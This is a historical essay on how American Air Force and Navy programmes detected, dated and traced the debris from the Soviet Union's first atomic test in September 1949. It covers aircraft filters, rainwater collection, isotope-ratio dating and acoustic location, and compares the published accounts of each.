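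Some 1,300 people supported the network directly or indirectly. Ground stations also collected samples, and a centre in Washington received the reports and could send up extra aircraft from the continental United States. Months of routine flying helped the staff measure the natural background and find faults. Certain B-29s repeatedly returned with signs of radioactive contact because they had been contaminated at Eniwetok, where they had flown close to the American explosions. By August 1949 the staff had enough experience to halve the alert threshold for aircraft filters.

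The Naval Research Laboratory in Washington ran a parallel effort, which Friedman helped to lead. Before Sandstone, its staff had sent large radiation counters to about 75 sites, from Panama to the Aleutian Islands. Some civilian physicists kept the work secret by running the counters at home. Victor Neher of the California Institute of Technology put a 400-pound unit in his attic, and John Tate, the editor of *The Physical Review*, had one in his backyard.

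Friedman and colleagues recall that detectors on the roof of their laboratory, more than 7,000 miles from Eniwetok, responded after the Sandstone tests. This seems to conflict with the Air Force's limit of about 600 miles for ground counters. The Navy's counters may have been more sensitive, since their design cancelled out much of the background from cosmic rays. But many of the Navy's counters elsewhere gave only marginal readings, and by September 1948 the laboratory had cut the network back to naval stations.

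The Navy found a better method using rainwater. Early in 1948 the staff noticed that a counter on the roof registered more radiation when it rained, and more still when they put a shallow tray over it to catch the water. To concentrate the radioactive particles, the chemists borrowed a method from Washington's waterworks, which cleared its reservoir with aluminium sulphate. The chemical forms soft flakes that carry suspended matter to the bottom. The chemists thought it could concentrate radioactive material by a factor of ten million.

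Luther Lockhart, one of the chemists, tried the method in June 1948 in the Virgin Islands, where people stored rainwater in concrete cisterns. He treated 2,500 gallons and brought back five gallons of sediment. The laboratory found isotopes of yttrium and cerium in the right proportions for fallout from Sandstone. Officials promptly classified the report Top Secret, and its two authors could not read it for a time because they lacked clearance.

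In July another chemist sampled ponds on two Alaskan islands, Shemya and Kodiak, and found no fission products. Debris from the Soviet Union was more likely to blow towards Alaska than debris from the three bombs the United States had exploded that spring, but the ponds held no detectable trace of the American bombs, so the result could not rule out a Soviet test. Friedman and colleagues go too far in concluding that no Soviet bomb had exploded in the air for several years.

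The laboratory's roof had absorbed so much debris from the American tests that every rain washed out radioactive material, even after janitors had scrubbed the roof. The Navy therefore bought clean corrugated aluminium roofs, each covering a thousand square feet, and set them up in Washington and on Kodiak with new gutters and a collecting tank. If a radioactive cloud passed over Kodiak in dry weather, the staff could wash down the roof to collect whatever had settled on it. The collectors were ready by April 1949, and the Kodiak samples showed no fission products before the Soviet test.

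### The fight over the budget

Friedman and colleagues contrast the $80,000 the Navy requested for its rainwater network with the $32 million AFOAT-1 wanted for flying filters on B-29s. The two sums probably did not cover the same kind of work, so comparing them probably makes the Air Force look more extravagant than it was. Northrup and Rock give a figure of $30 million for the fiscal year ending in June 1949, but for a whole research and development programme, including acoustic and seismic work. Weather squadrons were already flying long routes, so collecting samples on those flights cost much less than a new fleet would have.

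The Research and Development Board's Committee on Atomic Energy, under Oppenheimer, considered the request in August 1948. It approved only the work on sampling debris and on telling explosions from earthquakes. It thought acoustic methods did not justify more effort because they showed little promise at long range and gave ambiguous results. AFOAT-1 asked for another committee to review the decision, but the board upheld it. The $30 million programme shrank to $12 million and then to $6 million.

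The committee was right about what mattered most for a first detection, but it undervalued acoustic methods. A debris sample could prove that a bomb had exploded but gave only a rough location. When the Soviet Union tested its second bomb in 1951, AFOAT-1's expanded acoustic network located the explosion to within about 200 miles. More acoustic research in 1948 might have helped AFOAT-1 locate the first test more accurately, though it detected the test without that research.

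The dispute also drew in the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. General Omar Bradley, the Army's chief, complained that the Air Force was relying too much on untried seismic and acoustic methods and not enough on ordinary intelligence. In March 1949 Vandenberg, now the Air Force chief of staff, asked the Joint Chiefs for guidance to settle the argument with the board. They replied that it would be desirable to have the system working by mid-1950, although they had heard that this was no longer possible. CIA estimates also gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. If the Air Force had waited for the full system before beginning surveillance, it would have missed the first Soviet test even if the system had been ready by mid-1950.

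The board found the Joint Chiefs' answer too vague and appointed a panel of consultants to study the programme over the summer. The panel recommended cutting research on long-range detection and its budget for the new fiscal year, to $1.7 million less than AFOAT-1 had already committed. By 16 September 1949 higher officials had approved the cut and the board had ordered a halt to further spending, while laboratories were analysing debris that a weather plane had collected thirteen days earlier. Karl Compton, the board's chairman, agreed to reverse the order. Burr writes that once AFOAT-1 had detected the Soviet test, the Air Force got the money it wanted for a full network of acoustic, seismic and radiological stations.

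## Alert 112: catching the debris in September 1949

On 3 September 1949, a B-29 caught the debris on what Burr describes as a routine weather flight from Misawa, in northern Japan, to Eielson in Alaska. Gordin (2009), in *To Catch a Bug*, names the pilot as Lieutenant Robert Johnson. The crew pushed two filter holders, which airmen called "bug-catchers", out through the fuselage from an unpressurised part of the plane, and changed the filters in air at −60°F. One filter paper spent three hours in the airstream at 18,000 feet.

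After the plane landed, technicians at Eielson measured 85 counts per minute from this paper. Northrup and Rock recall that the news reached AFOAT-1's Data Analysis Center in Washington shortly after dinner that Saturday, as the system's 112th alert. Almost immediately, the technicians measured 153 counts per minute from another paper from the same plane.

The station sent the 153-count paper to Tracerlab in California. It travelled on ordinary flights and took three days to arrive, which suggests that nobody yet considered the matter urgent. The technicians in Alaska kept the 85-count paper and measured it repeatedly to see how quickly its radioactivity decayed.

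Air always contains some natural radioactivity, mostly from radon, a gas that seeps out of rock and soil. Radon decays into solid particles that stick to filters. The most common of these have half-lives of less than half an hour, so they had almost vanished after the technicians' usual four-hour wait. Another, lead-212, has a half-life of 10.6 hours, so about a fifth of it remains after a day.

Fission products fade at a different rate. The total radioactivity of a mixture falls roughly in proportion to its age raised to the power −1.2. The Soviet debris was about five days old when Johnson's plane met it, so over the next day it should have kept about 80 per cent of its radioactivity:

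(6 ÷ 5)^−1.2 ≈ 0.80

Debris from the American tests of spring 1948 was about sixteen months old by September 1949 and would have lost only a quarter of one per cent of its radioactivity in a day. Repeated readings could therefore distinguish fresh fission products from natural radioactivity and from old contamination on the aircraft. The staff in Washington spent the Sunday and Monday of the Labor Day weekend plotting the readings as they arrived. But a decay curve was poor evidence of whether the fission products came from a bomb or a damaged reactor, so the staff also needed Tracerlab's chemical analysis.

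### Where to set the threshold

AFOAT-1 had to decide how radioactive a filter should be before it triggered an alert. The natural radioactivity on the filters varied, and debris from the thin edge of a bomb's cloud might add no more than this variation. If the threshold was too high, the staff would miss weak samples of debris, but if it was too low, they would keep sending up aircraft and occupying the laboratory to investigate natural radioactivity.

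After Sandstone, they set the alert threshold at 100 counts per minute for aircraft filters and 300 for ground filters, because air near the ground usually contains more radon. On 1 August 1949 they lowered the aircraft threshold to 50. By then they could discount readings from the B-29s contaminated at Eniwetok, so the lower threshold probably did not cause many new alerts.

It made sense to accept many false alarms, because each took only some flying time and a few days of laboratory work, while missing a Soviet test could leave the government planning as if it still had an atomic monopoly. But if one filter missed the debris, a later flight could still catch it, since the debris stayed in the air for weeks and the weather planes flew every day.

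The lower threshold turned out to make little difference to the detection of the Soviet test. Under the old rule, the 85-count paper would not have caused an alert, but the 153-count paper would have done so almost immediately afterwards. Even if the plane had carried only the weaker paper, a filter from another flight registered 1,000 counts per minute two days later. The new rule therefore gained the staff a few minutes, and could not have gained them much more than two days. (*Invention & Technology* puts the sample from Johnson's flight at four times the alert level, which is too high for either paper. Against a threshold of 50, the two readings were 1.7 and 3.1 times the alert level.)

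### After 111 false alarms

AFOAT-1 treated every alert as a possible Soviet test until its staff could explain it. They had attributed all 111 earlier alerts to volcanic eruptions, earthquakes or normal variation in background radioactivity. Alerts had averaged one every three or four days if the numbering began with interim surveillance in August 1948, or one every day and a half if it began in April 1949, when the network was running regularly.

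The filter paper that registered 85 counts per minute was also less radioactive than many of the samples behind those false alarms. Gordin writes that 111 earlier readings had exceeded 50 counts per minute, but the threshold for aircraft filters was 100 until August, so any aircraft filter that caused an alert before then must have registered at least that much.

A rough calculation shows how little a single alert proved. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event from its past record, even if it has never happened, by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to that record. After 111 alerts without a bomb, the rule gives a 1 in 113 chance that a bomb caused the next alert.

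To put the chance of a bomb at 50 per cent, the staff needed further evidence that was 112 times as probable after a bomb test as after a false alarm. To put it at 99 per cent, the evidence had to be about 11,000 times as probable. Anyone who trusted the CIA's forecast would have started with longer odds against a bomb and needed still stronger evidence.

The 153-count paper could not provide independent confirmation, because whatever had contaminated one paper on the plane could have contaminated the other. Readings from other aircraft were better evidence, since they ruled out a dirty plane or a faulty counter. Chemical analysis was better still, because it could identify fresh fission products, which volcanoes do not produce. Tracerlab telephoned at 3.30 on the morning of Wednesday 7 September to report that it had found barium and cerium, and again before nine to report molybdenum. Months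 of practice on earlier false alarms had helped the laboratory.

According to *Invention & Technology*, standard tests quickly ruled out a natural cause, but Hillenkoetter was still considering a volcano two days after Tracerlab's calls. In his memorandum of 9 September, he noted that a volcano had erupted in the islands north of Japan on 2 September, the day before Johnson's flight, and might well have put radioactive material into the air. He may not have heard about Tracerlab's results, or may have wanted a second laboratory to confirm them. Truman received confirmation of a Soviet test twelve days later, according to *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia's First Nuclear Test* (Lynch, 2019).

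### Following the cloud

While the 153-count paper was on its way to California, the staff in Washington had to decide where to look for more debris. Johnson's plane might have met the leading edge of a radioactive cloud, in which case most of the debris was still to the west and would arrive over the next few days. If the plane had met the tail end, most of the debris had already moved east towards North America. The staff scheduled flights in both directions, from Alaska to Hawaii on Sunday and from California to Alaska on Monday. Later they sent another plane over the Beaufort Sea, north of Alaska.

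On Monday 5 September a plane from Guam collected the 1,000-count sample at 10,000 feet over the North Pacific. The count was more than six times the higher reading from Johnson's flight, so he had probably met the leading edge of the debris, with denser debris behind it. The comparison is inexact because the planes were in different places and the Guam plane flew 8,000 feet lower. The flights to Hawaii and from California also found debris.

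AFOAT-1 then collected as much debris as it could. Between 3 and 16 September the weather service flew 92 special flights in addition to its normal schedule. They ranged from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles, and brought back more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of which measured above 1,000 counts per minute, at least twenty times the new threshold and ten times the old one. The flights gave the chemists far more material than Johnson's two filter papers had, and showed the meteorologists where the cloud had been on particular days.

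By the second weekend, the cloud was crossing the Atlantic. Truman agreed that the British should know, and on 10 September American officials hurried Alex Longair, a scientific attaché at the British Embassy in Washington, into the telex room and told him about the investigation. In a teletype conference, the Americans told London that radioactive air was about to pass north of Scotland. They expected about a quarter of a disintegration per minute in each cubic foot. At that concentration, about 200 cubic feet of air contains enough debris for 50 disintegrations per minute, and an aircraft filter takes in far more air than that in three hours.

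Britain flew its own sampling routes, called Bismuth and Nocturnal, but according to Burr the next routine flight was not due until 14 September. The British sent up extra planes and found the debris. Their most radioactive filter collected roughly twenty times as much activity as any British filter had after Sandstone, on flights of similar length and height. The largest Sandstone explosion was more than twice as powerful as the Soviet one, so the higher activity must come mainly from how much debris reached the air near Britain.

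The British flights tested the American account of the cloud. The meteorologists had predicted that radioactive air would pass north of Scotland, and British crews found it with their own filters. The flights could not show whether Britain would have detected the Soviet test without help, however, because the Americans had told the crews when and where to look.

### The rain at Kodiak and Washington

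The Navy's rainwater collectors were a separate check on the Air Force's filters. They had already been useful in mid-August, when the Naval Research Laboratory found no bomb debris after AFOAT-1 sent it a false alert about a possible test.

Friedman and colleagues report that the Navy's large gamma-ray detector on Kodiak gave strong signals when it rained during 6–12 and 13–17 September. At the Navy's laboratory in Washington, the air monitor showed a rise in radioactivity on 10 September, and the staff collected the next rain on the 13th. Special flights brought the sediment from the Kodiak rainwater to Washington.

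| Date in September 1949 | Place | What the instruments showed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Between Japan and Alaska, 18,000 feet | 85 and 153 counts per minute | Northrup and Rock |
| 5 | North Pacific, 10,000 feet | 1,000 counts per minute | Gordin |
| 6–12 | Kodiak | Strong gamma-ray signal in rain | Friedman and colleagues |
| 10 | Washington | Raised reading on the air monitor | Friedman and colleagues |
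| 13–17 | Kodiak | Strong gamma-ray signal in rain | Friedman and colleagues |

The chemists measured tens of thousands of counts per minute from the main fission products in the Kodiak sediment, over a hundred times the reading from Johnson's stronger filter paper. The count was so high because rain had washed debris out of a great depth of air onto a thousand square feet of roof, and the chemists had then concentrated it. A filter that the Air Force sent them from a flight between Japan and Alaska gave only a few counts per minute, so they put it aside and continued with the rain samples. The Kodiak sample also contained enough material for them to separate a little plutonium.

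The Navy would probably have detected the Soviet test without the Air Force. Its detectors on Kodiak ran continuously, and the staff had standing orders to treat the rainwater whenever their air filters showed anything unusual. By 22 September the laboratory had reported that an atomic explosion had occurred recently, probably no earlier than 24 August. The Navy would have been alerted three to nine days later than AFOAT-1 was, depending on when the signal appeared between 6 and 12 September.

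But the Navy had only two rainwater stations, so it would have had much more trouble tracing the debris to its source. The Air Force had samples from much of the northern hemisphere, while the Navy could tell only that debris had reached Alaska and then Washington. The Navy also could not easily have warned the British in time, because the Washington monitor did not respond until 10 September, the day the Americans contacted London.

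Critics complained that the rainwater method depended on rain falling on one of the stations. Friedman and colleagues reply that they always got rain when they needed it during the project. That record may owe something to luck, but the stations could still have been useful in a dry week. The Washington air monitor detected the debris three days before the staff collected any rain, and the staff on Kodiak could wash fallout off the roof.

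They also believe that most or all of the American stations in the Navy's original network of about 75 gamma-ray detectors would have recorded the Soviet test if the Navy had kept them running. This seems optimistic, since many of those detectors had given only marginal readings after Sandstone. Even a few more detections would have helped trace the cloud.

### How much was luck

Johnson's plane was lucky to meet the cloud as early as 3 September, but AFOAT-1 did not depend on that one flight. The Air Force flew daily routes chosen to intercept air from the Soviet Union. A plane could also detect the debris without flying at the best height. Johnson collected a weak sample at 18,000 feet, and two days later a plane at 10,000 feet collected a strong one. The aircraft would have missed the test only if every flight had missed the cloud, which later produced more than 500 radioactive samples.

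The timing was more fortunate, because the Air Force's regular flights from Alaska and the Navy's collection from clean roofs had started only in April 1949, less than five months before the Soviet test. Corroded fuel tubes stopped the Soviet production reactor for about two months that winter and may have delayed the test by about as long. But even a test at the end of June would have come after both services had started regular sampling. The Air Force's threshold would still have been 100 counts per minute, which the 153-count paper exceeded.

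The Americans were also lucky in how the Soviet Union tested its bomb. Gordin notes that many experts had considered airborne sampling easy to evade, because a government could explode its bomb at high altitude to reduce the fallout. Soviet leaders did not know about the American flights, so they had no reason to take that precaution and tested the bomb on a tower.

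## How the debris was dated, identified and traced

By 16 September 1949 AFOAT-1 had more than 500 radioactive samples, and its chemists had already found fresh fission products in some of them. The chemists still had to work out when the fission had happened and what sort of device had caused it, and meteorologists had to trace where the debris had come from.

### From filter paper to separated elements

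Tracerlab analysed most of the filters at its new laboratory in Berkeley, California. Lloyd Zumwalt, who ran the lab, recalled decades later that his group worked around the clock for two weeks and that he slept no more than four hours a day, according to *Invention & Technology*. The company had developed its method hurriedly for the Sandstone tests of 1948, and the U.S. Air Force's *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam Vol IV* describes that early version step by step.

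The chemists usually cut a filter paper in half and kept one half in reserve. They soaked the other half in hot acid, which broke up the paper and dissolved most of the debris. Then they burned what was left of the paper and measured the ash to see how much radioactivity the acid had missed. They boiled the solution down to about 25 millilitres, measured a small portion, and divided the rest into three parts to extract different elements.

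The debris contained far too little of any fission product to see or weigh. An amount of barium-140 that undergoes 100 decays a minute contains about 2.6 million atoms and weighs less than a billionth of a microgram. To separate such small amounts, chemists add a few milligrams of the element's stable form, called a carrier. Radioactive barium behaves chemically like stable barium, so when a reagent turns the carrier into an insoluble solid, the radioactive atoms come out of solution with it. Tracerlab's chemists collected each solid on a one-inch circle of filter paper, mounted it on card under cellophane and placed it beneath a Geiger counter.

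A Geiger counter registers decays without identifying the element, so the chemists also had to check that they had separated the right one. They measured a sample repeatedly to find its half-life. They also placed aluminium sheets of increasing thickness between the sample and the counter to see how far its beta particles (fast electrons) penetrated. The penetration depends on the particles' energy, which differs between isotopes. If the chemistry, the half-life and the energy all matched the same isotope, there was little doubt about the identification.

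These methods could easily show that fission products were present, but they measured quantity only roughly. Tracerlab described its Sandstone results as only "semi-quantitative". The chemists had not weighed the carrier they recovered, so they did not know how much of each element they had lost. The two halves of a filter paper could also differ in radioactivity by as much as 40 per cent. When the chemists laid filter papers on photographic film, they got scattered dark spots instead of the even grey they had expected. This showed that most of the radioactivity was in a fairly small number of particles, so a few more on one side of the cut could make a large difference.

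Chemical losses were the more serious problem for dating. Chemists date debris by comparing two elements from the same sample, so the date is affected if they lose more of one element than of the other, but not if one half of the paper holds more debris. Tracerlab had improved by the time of the Soviet test. Burr credits much of the improvement to Roderick Spence of Los Alamos and writes that by then the company could analyse bomb debris as well as the Atomic Energy Commission could.

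### Dating by ratio

An isotope's decay constant is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by its half-life. If an isotope has a decay constant of a, its radioactivity after time t is its starting value multiplied by e^−at. A second isotope formed at the same moment, with a decay constant of b, follows the same rule. Dividing one by the other gives the ratio between them:

R(t) = R₀ e^−(a − b)t

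R₀ is the ratio at the moment of fission. Rearranging the formula gives the age of the debris:

t = ln(R₀ ÷ R) ÷ (a − b)

The size of the sample drops out, because a filter that catches twice as much debris catches twice as much of both isotopes.

Take barium-140, with a half-life of 12.75 days, and zirconium-95, with a half-life of about 64 days. Their decay constants are 0.0544 and 0.0108 per day, a difference of about 0.0435, so the ratio of barium to zirconium halves roughly every 16 days. Suppose a chemist finds that the ratio has fallen to 60 per cent of its starting value:

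t = ln(1 ÷ 0.60) ÷ 0.0435 ≈ 11.7 days

If the chemist made this measurement on 10 September, the atoms split on about 29 August.

The chemist has to know R₀ in advance. Measuring the same sample again a week later does not help, because the ratio halves every 16 days whether the debris is a week old or a year old. The chemist can find R₀ by exposing uranium or plutonium to neutrons at a known time and putting it through the same chemistry and counters as the debris. Errors that affect both samples equally then cancel. Northrup and Rock record that Tracerlab calibrated its methods on material that Los Alamos had irradiated.

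The precision of the date depends largely on which isotopes are compared. If the chemist overestimates the barium–zirconium ratio by 10 per cent, the calculated age is about 2.2 days too short. The ratio of molybdenum-99 to barium-140 changes much faster, halving every three and a half days, because molybdenum-99 has a half-life of only 2.75 days. A 10 per cent error in this ratio shifts the date by only about half a day. But the molybdenum soon decays, and only about a tenth of it was left when Tracerlab reported finding it on 7 September, nine days after the explosion.

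The starting ratio also depends on what the bomb was made of. Plutonium-239 produces roughly 15 per cent more barium-140, relative to zirconium-95, than uranium-235 does. A chemist using this pair who assumed the wrong fuel would therefore misdate the explosion by about three days.

The fireball can distort the ratio too. Most barium-140 begins as xenon, a gas, and takes a minute or two to become barium, while zirconium condenses readily. Particles that form early may therefore contain too little barium and appear older than they are. Comparing many samples reduces the effect of random errors but does not correct a starting ratio that is wrong for all of them.

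A simpler method, which needed no chemistry, was to estimate the age of the debris on a filter from how fast the filter's total radioactivity faded. Tracerlab thought this method promising after Sandstone, but its counters had given a decay exponent of −1.0 instead of the usual −1.2. An analyst who used −1.2 with those counters would overestimate the age by a fifth, or one day for debris five days old and four days for debris twenty days old. Natural radioactivity could also interfere with the readings for up to three days after a flight.

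### Why the dates had to agree

Two of the four explanations Hillenkoetter was considering on 9 September involved ordinary nuclear plants: gases from Hanford, and waste or an accident at a Soviet site. Both could put fission products into the air. To rule them out, the chemists could calculate the debris's age from several pairs of isotopes and see whether the results agreed.

After an explosion, every pair of isotopes should give the same date, within measurement error. In a running reactor, short-lived isotopes soon decay as fast as the reactor makes them, so nearly all those present at any time were made recently, while long-lived ones accumulate for months.

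If a reactor ran steadily for 100 days and then leaked, chemists who analysed the material at once and assumed it came from an explosion would calculate an age of about 8 days from the ratio of molybdenum to barium, but about 28 days from the ratio of barium to zirconium. The 20-day gap would remain if they analysed the material later, because both calculated ages increase by a day each day. The gap is also much larger than the errors that a 10 per cent mistake in the ratios would cause, which are half a day for the first and 2.2 days for the second. Chemists could therefore distinguish an explosion from a leak at a working reactor even with fairly rough measurements.

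*Invention & Technology* calls these dates "radioactive birthdays" and says the isotopes could have come from an atomic explosion only if all the birthdays were identical. It says Tracerlab separated barium, cerium, lead, molybdenum and zirconium. Fission produces practically no lead, so Tracerlab may have separated it to measure the natural background from radon.

Matching dates do not quite prove that the debris came from a bomb, because a new reactor that ran out of control in a single burst would also make all its fission products at once. But such an accident would also have had to spread them over much of the northern hemisphere and fit the other evidence about which material had fissioned.

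Three American laboratories examined the debris, using partly different samples. Tracerlab had the aircraft filters, and AFOAT-1 sent a separate filter paper to Spence's group at Los Alamos. The Naval Research Laboratory worked mainly on rainwater sediment from Kodiak. The Navy's work was a more independent check on Tracerlab than Los Alamos's was, because Spence had helped to develop Tracerlab's methods and Los Alamos had supplied its calibration material. A mistake in that material could have affected both laboratories, but it could hardly explain the fission products in rain collected from a clean aluminium roof in Alaska.

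### What the bomb was made of

Debris particles condense from the vapour of the whole bomb, so a filter that caught fission products from the Soviet device could also catch traces of its core and tamper. Tracerlab had isolated 300 such particles from the Sandstone debris. They were 2 to 45 thousandths of a millimetre across, and each contained a very large number of fission-product atoms.

The chemists identified the tamper from neptunium-239. This isotope forms when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and becomes uranium-239, which decays into neptunium within hours. A natural-uranium tamper around an exploding core therefore produces a lot of neptunium. A reactor running on natural uranium also produces it, so the chemists had to measure the ratio of neptunium to fission products.

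This required a calibration Tracerlab had not yet done. According to Northrup and Rock, somebody urgently called Los Alamos, which irradiated the material over the weekend of 10 September and delivered it to Tracerlab on the Monday. Speed mattered because neptunium-239 has a half-life of less than two and a half days. By that Monday, two weeks after the explosion, less than 2 per cent of the original amount remained.

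The chemists also needed a reliable date for the explosion to calculate the initial amount of neptunium. A one-day error changes the result by about a third. With the new calibration, they firmly concluded that the Soviet device contained natural uranium.

Before Truman's announcement, AFOAT-1 reported that the Soviet device was a plutonium bomb with a uranium tamper. Burr lists this among the findings attached to a 22 September memorandum to the Secretary of Defense. The best direct evidence of plutonium, from the Kodiak rainwater, came later, so AFOAT-1 must have had some other reason to think the core was plutonium.

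The fission products may have supplied the evidence that the bomb used plutonium. Northrup and Rock list silver-111 among the isotopes that the chemists had identified by then, along with isotopes of barium, zirconium and ruthenium. Fission seldom produces silver, but plutonium-239 produces silver-111 roughly ten times as often as uranium-235 does, so a relatively large amount would have been a strong sign of plutonium. The outside experts who reviewed the evidence also thought the bomb's composition was similar to that of the first American test device, which used plutonium.

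The Navy's chemists then looked for plutonium itself in the Kodiak samples. Friedman and colleagues recall that Richard Baus and Luther Lockhart separated a plutonium fraction that gave about ten counts a minute of alpha particles, the heavy, short-range particles that plutonium emits. That count rate corresponds to roughly a ten-billionth of a gram of plutonium.

Maurice Shapiro, of the laboratory's cosmic-ray group, recorded the alpha particles in thick photographic emulsion and measured their tracks under a microscope. Each alpha-emitting isotope gives off particles with characteristic energies, and a more energetic particle leaves a longer track. The track lengths were consistent with plutonium.

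Finding plutonium in the debris did not quite prove that the bomb had a plutonium core. A uranium-235 bomb with a natural-uranium tamper would also leave some plutonium, because neptunium-239 formed in the tamper decays into plutonium-239. A plutonium bomb should leave much more, because the explosion scatters most of the core before it can split.

The mixture of isotopes provided a further check. Plutonium-239 can become plutonium-240 by absorbing another neutron, so the proportions depend on the material's exposure to neutrons. Los Alamos purified the Navy's sample, and a plutonium chemist from the University of California's laboratory examined it. Northrup and Rock report that its composition indicated a nuclear explosion and not a reactor accident. This confirmation came after Truman had announced the Soviet test.

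The Navy's scientists regarded the plutonium finding as one of the most closely guarded secrets of the surveillance programme. On 28 October 1949 Sumner Pike, an atomic energy commissioner, mentioned it casually in an after-dinner speech at a conference on Geiger counters. Reporters were in the room, as was Willard Libby, the chemist then developing radiocarbon dating. Friedman and colleagues write that the few people who understood the remark "had our hearts in our throats", but nobody else seems to have noticed. The finding stayed classified for more than twelve years.

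The Soviets had copied the design of the Nagasaki bomb, but the debris could not have shown this, because it contained evidence of the bomb's materials and very little about how the parts fitted together. A country with plutonium and plenty of natural uranium could have chosen the same materials without stolen drawings, since natural uranium is dense, reflects neutrons and is much cheaper than uranium-235. *Invention & Technology* nevertheless calls the Soviet device "a virtual carbon copy" of the Nagasaki bomb and says the similarity showed that the Soviets had spied on a massive scale.

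### Running the winds backwards

Meteorologists traced the debris to its source by working backward along the path of the air that carried it. They started with the time, place and altitude at which an aircraft had collected a sample. They used charts of the upper winds to estimate where that air had been twelve hours earlier, then went back another twelve with the previous chart, and so on. The resulting line on the map was called a trajectory.

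To work out how far back along a trajectory the explosion took place, the meteorologists needed the age of the debris, which the chemists supplied. The meteorologists could partly check the chemists' date by comparing trajectories from samples collected on different days and at different heights. If all the debris came from one explosion, the trajectories should meet at the same place and time.

Small errors in the estimated wind or the debris's age caused large errors in the calculated source. Johnson's plane met the debris about 3,500 miles from Semipalatinsk, five days after the explosion, so the debris had travelled at an average of about 30 miles an hour. An error of 5 miles an hour in the average wind would move the calculated source by 600 miles, and an error of one day in the age would move it by about 700.

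The method also wrongly assumed that the debris had stayed at the same height. Large weather systems carry air up and down, and particles slowly fall through it into winds that may blow in another direction. Meteorologists can trace the air more accurately with isentropic analysis, which follows it along the surfaces it stays on when it rises and sinks without gaining or losing heat. Machta, writing about debris from a Soviet test in September 1961, calls this technique one of the two most valuable improvements on the Weather Bureau's earlier methods. The 1949 analysts probably relied more on winds at fixed heights.

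Aircraft filters were better than rainwater for this purpose. An aircraft collected its sample at a known height over a few hours, but debris in rain might have come from almost any level of the cloud. Machta reported that in 1961 debris appeared at ground level several days after its predicted arrival at 30,000 feet, and he attributed the delay to the time it took to mix downward or settle. The rain from Kodiak would therefore have been a much less certain starting point for meteorologists, although it provided the chemists' strongest samples.

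Northrup and Rock report that before the announcement the air tracks placed the source over Asia, between the 35th and 170th meridians east. Those lines are about 6,000 miles apart at the latitude of Semipalatinsk. The area between them stretched from near Moscow almost to the Bering Sea and, with no limit on latitude, included China and India as well as most of the Soviet Union. General Vandenberg therefore told the Secretary of Defense that the explosion had taken place "over the Asiatic land mass".

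The winds therefore ruled out Hanford and the American test sites in the Pacific as sources, but they could not be used to distinguish the Soviet Union from its neighbours. Officials attributed the bomb to the Soviets because they thought no other country in the area could make one. They already had good evidence of a large Soviet programme from the calcium, the heavy-water plants and the suspected plutonium extraction plant. This evidence had not led to a correct forecast of the date, but it helped officials identify who had carried out the test.

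The Weather Bureau issued its detailed report on 29 September, six days after Truman spoke. It traced the samples to an explosion between 27 and 29 August.

### Weak signals at two stations

Sound or ground waves would have located the explosion much more precisely, but AFOAT-1 found neither at first. The Signal Corps saw no pressure wave from the test in its acoustic records, and the Coast and Geodetic Survey's stations recorded no ground wave from the Soviet Union. Northrup and Rock write that without these data AFOAT-1 could not closely determine the explosion's place, time or yield (the energy released).

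After the announcement, analysts re-examined the acoustic records closely and found weak signals at two stations. These placed the explosion at Semipalatinsk at 0100 Greenwich Mean Time (GMT), or 7 a.m. local time, with a yield of about 20 kilotons of TNT. The chemists' dates probably helped the analysts recognise the signals by narrowing the search to a few days of records. A faint wave that looks like noise in months of recordings may stand out in a shorter period when two stations register it at compatible times.

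Two stations are enough to locate an explosion if each has several microphones spread over the ground. The sound wave reaches the microphones at slightly different times, and the delays show which direction it came from. Lines drawn from the two stations in those directions cross near the source. Analysts can then calculate when the explosion happened by dividing the distance to a station by the speed of sound and subtracting the result from the arrival time recorded there.

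Burr notes that American intelligence could apparently fix the site to within 100 miles and the time to within ten minutes. The two figures are consistent, since a pressure wave travels a little over 100 miles in ten minutes. This location was much more precise than the one from the wind tracks, and it did not require assuming which Asian country had a bomb programme.

The acoustic signals had also travelled surprisingly far. Even western Germany and northern Japan were well beyond the range at which acoustic instruments had detected the Sandstone explosions. Unless a station was much closer to Semipalatinsk, the acoustic network was more sensitive than those tests had suggested. High-altitude winds may explain the difference, since they can carry sound much farther in one direction than in another. The signals were still too weak to have triggered an alert by themselves.

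Pressure waves also carry information about yield. Time's *Detecting the Tests* explains that an explosion in the lower atmosphere puts almost half its energy into shock waves, which turn into sound and then into slow fluctuations of air pressure. Larger explosions produce slower fluctuations, so analysts can estimate yield from the period, which is the time between successive peaks. They need data from earlier explosions of known yield to draw the curve relating period to yield, and in 1949 the United States had few. Analysts were still revising the curve after an American test series in 1955, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Revised Acoustic Signal Period vs. Yield Data* (1956).

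The estimate of 20 kilotons was nonetheless close to the actual yield of about 22. *Invention & Technology* attributes the estimate to the quantity of debris and knowledge of weather patterns. Northrup and Rock's account is more convincing, partly because Northrup was AFOAT-1's technical director. To calculate the yield from debris on filters, analysts would have needed to know what fraction of the cloud the aircraft had caught, which nobody could measure. They could have compared fission products with leftover plutonium to find what share of the plutonium had split, but they would then have had to guess how much the bomb contained.

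### Tracerlab's date

Sources disagree about how precisely the chemists dated the explosion. *Invention & Technology* says Los Alamos and the Navy could date it only to within a few weeks, while Tracerlab put it at 0000 GMT on 29 August, one hour before the actual time. The official reports from 1949 gave much wider limits.

| Reported | Who | Date of the explosion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 1949 | AFOAT-1 | 27 to 30 August | Burr |
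| 22 September 1949 | General Vandenberg | 26 to 29 August | Burr |
| 22 September 1949 | Naval Research Laboratory | Probably not before 24 August | Friedman and colleagues |
| 29 September 1949 | Weather Bureau | 27 to 29 August | Burr |
| 4 October 1949 | Los Alamos | Fission products probably a month old or less | Burr |
| After the announcement | AFOAT-1, from acoustic records | 0100 GMT on 29 August | Northrup and Rock |

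The Navy narrowed the date of the explosion to a period of about ten days, rather than a few weeks. It put the explosion no earlier than 24 August, and an aircraft had collected the debris on 3 September.

Tracerlab's figure is probably a best estimate that later writers mistook for a precise measurement. AFOAT-1 drew on Tracerlab's work for its range of 27 to 30 August. Counting both end dates, that range covers four days, and its midpoint is 0000 GMT on 29 August. Tracerlab could well have calculated midnight as the most likely time, with an error of up to two days either way.

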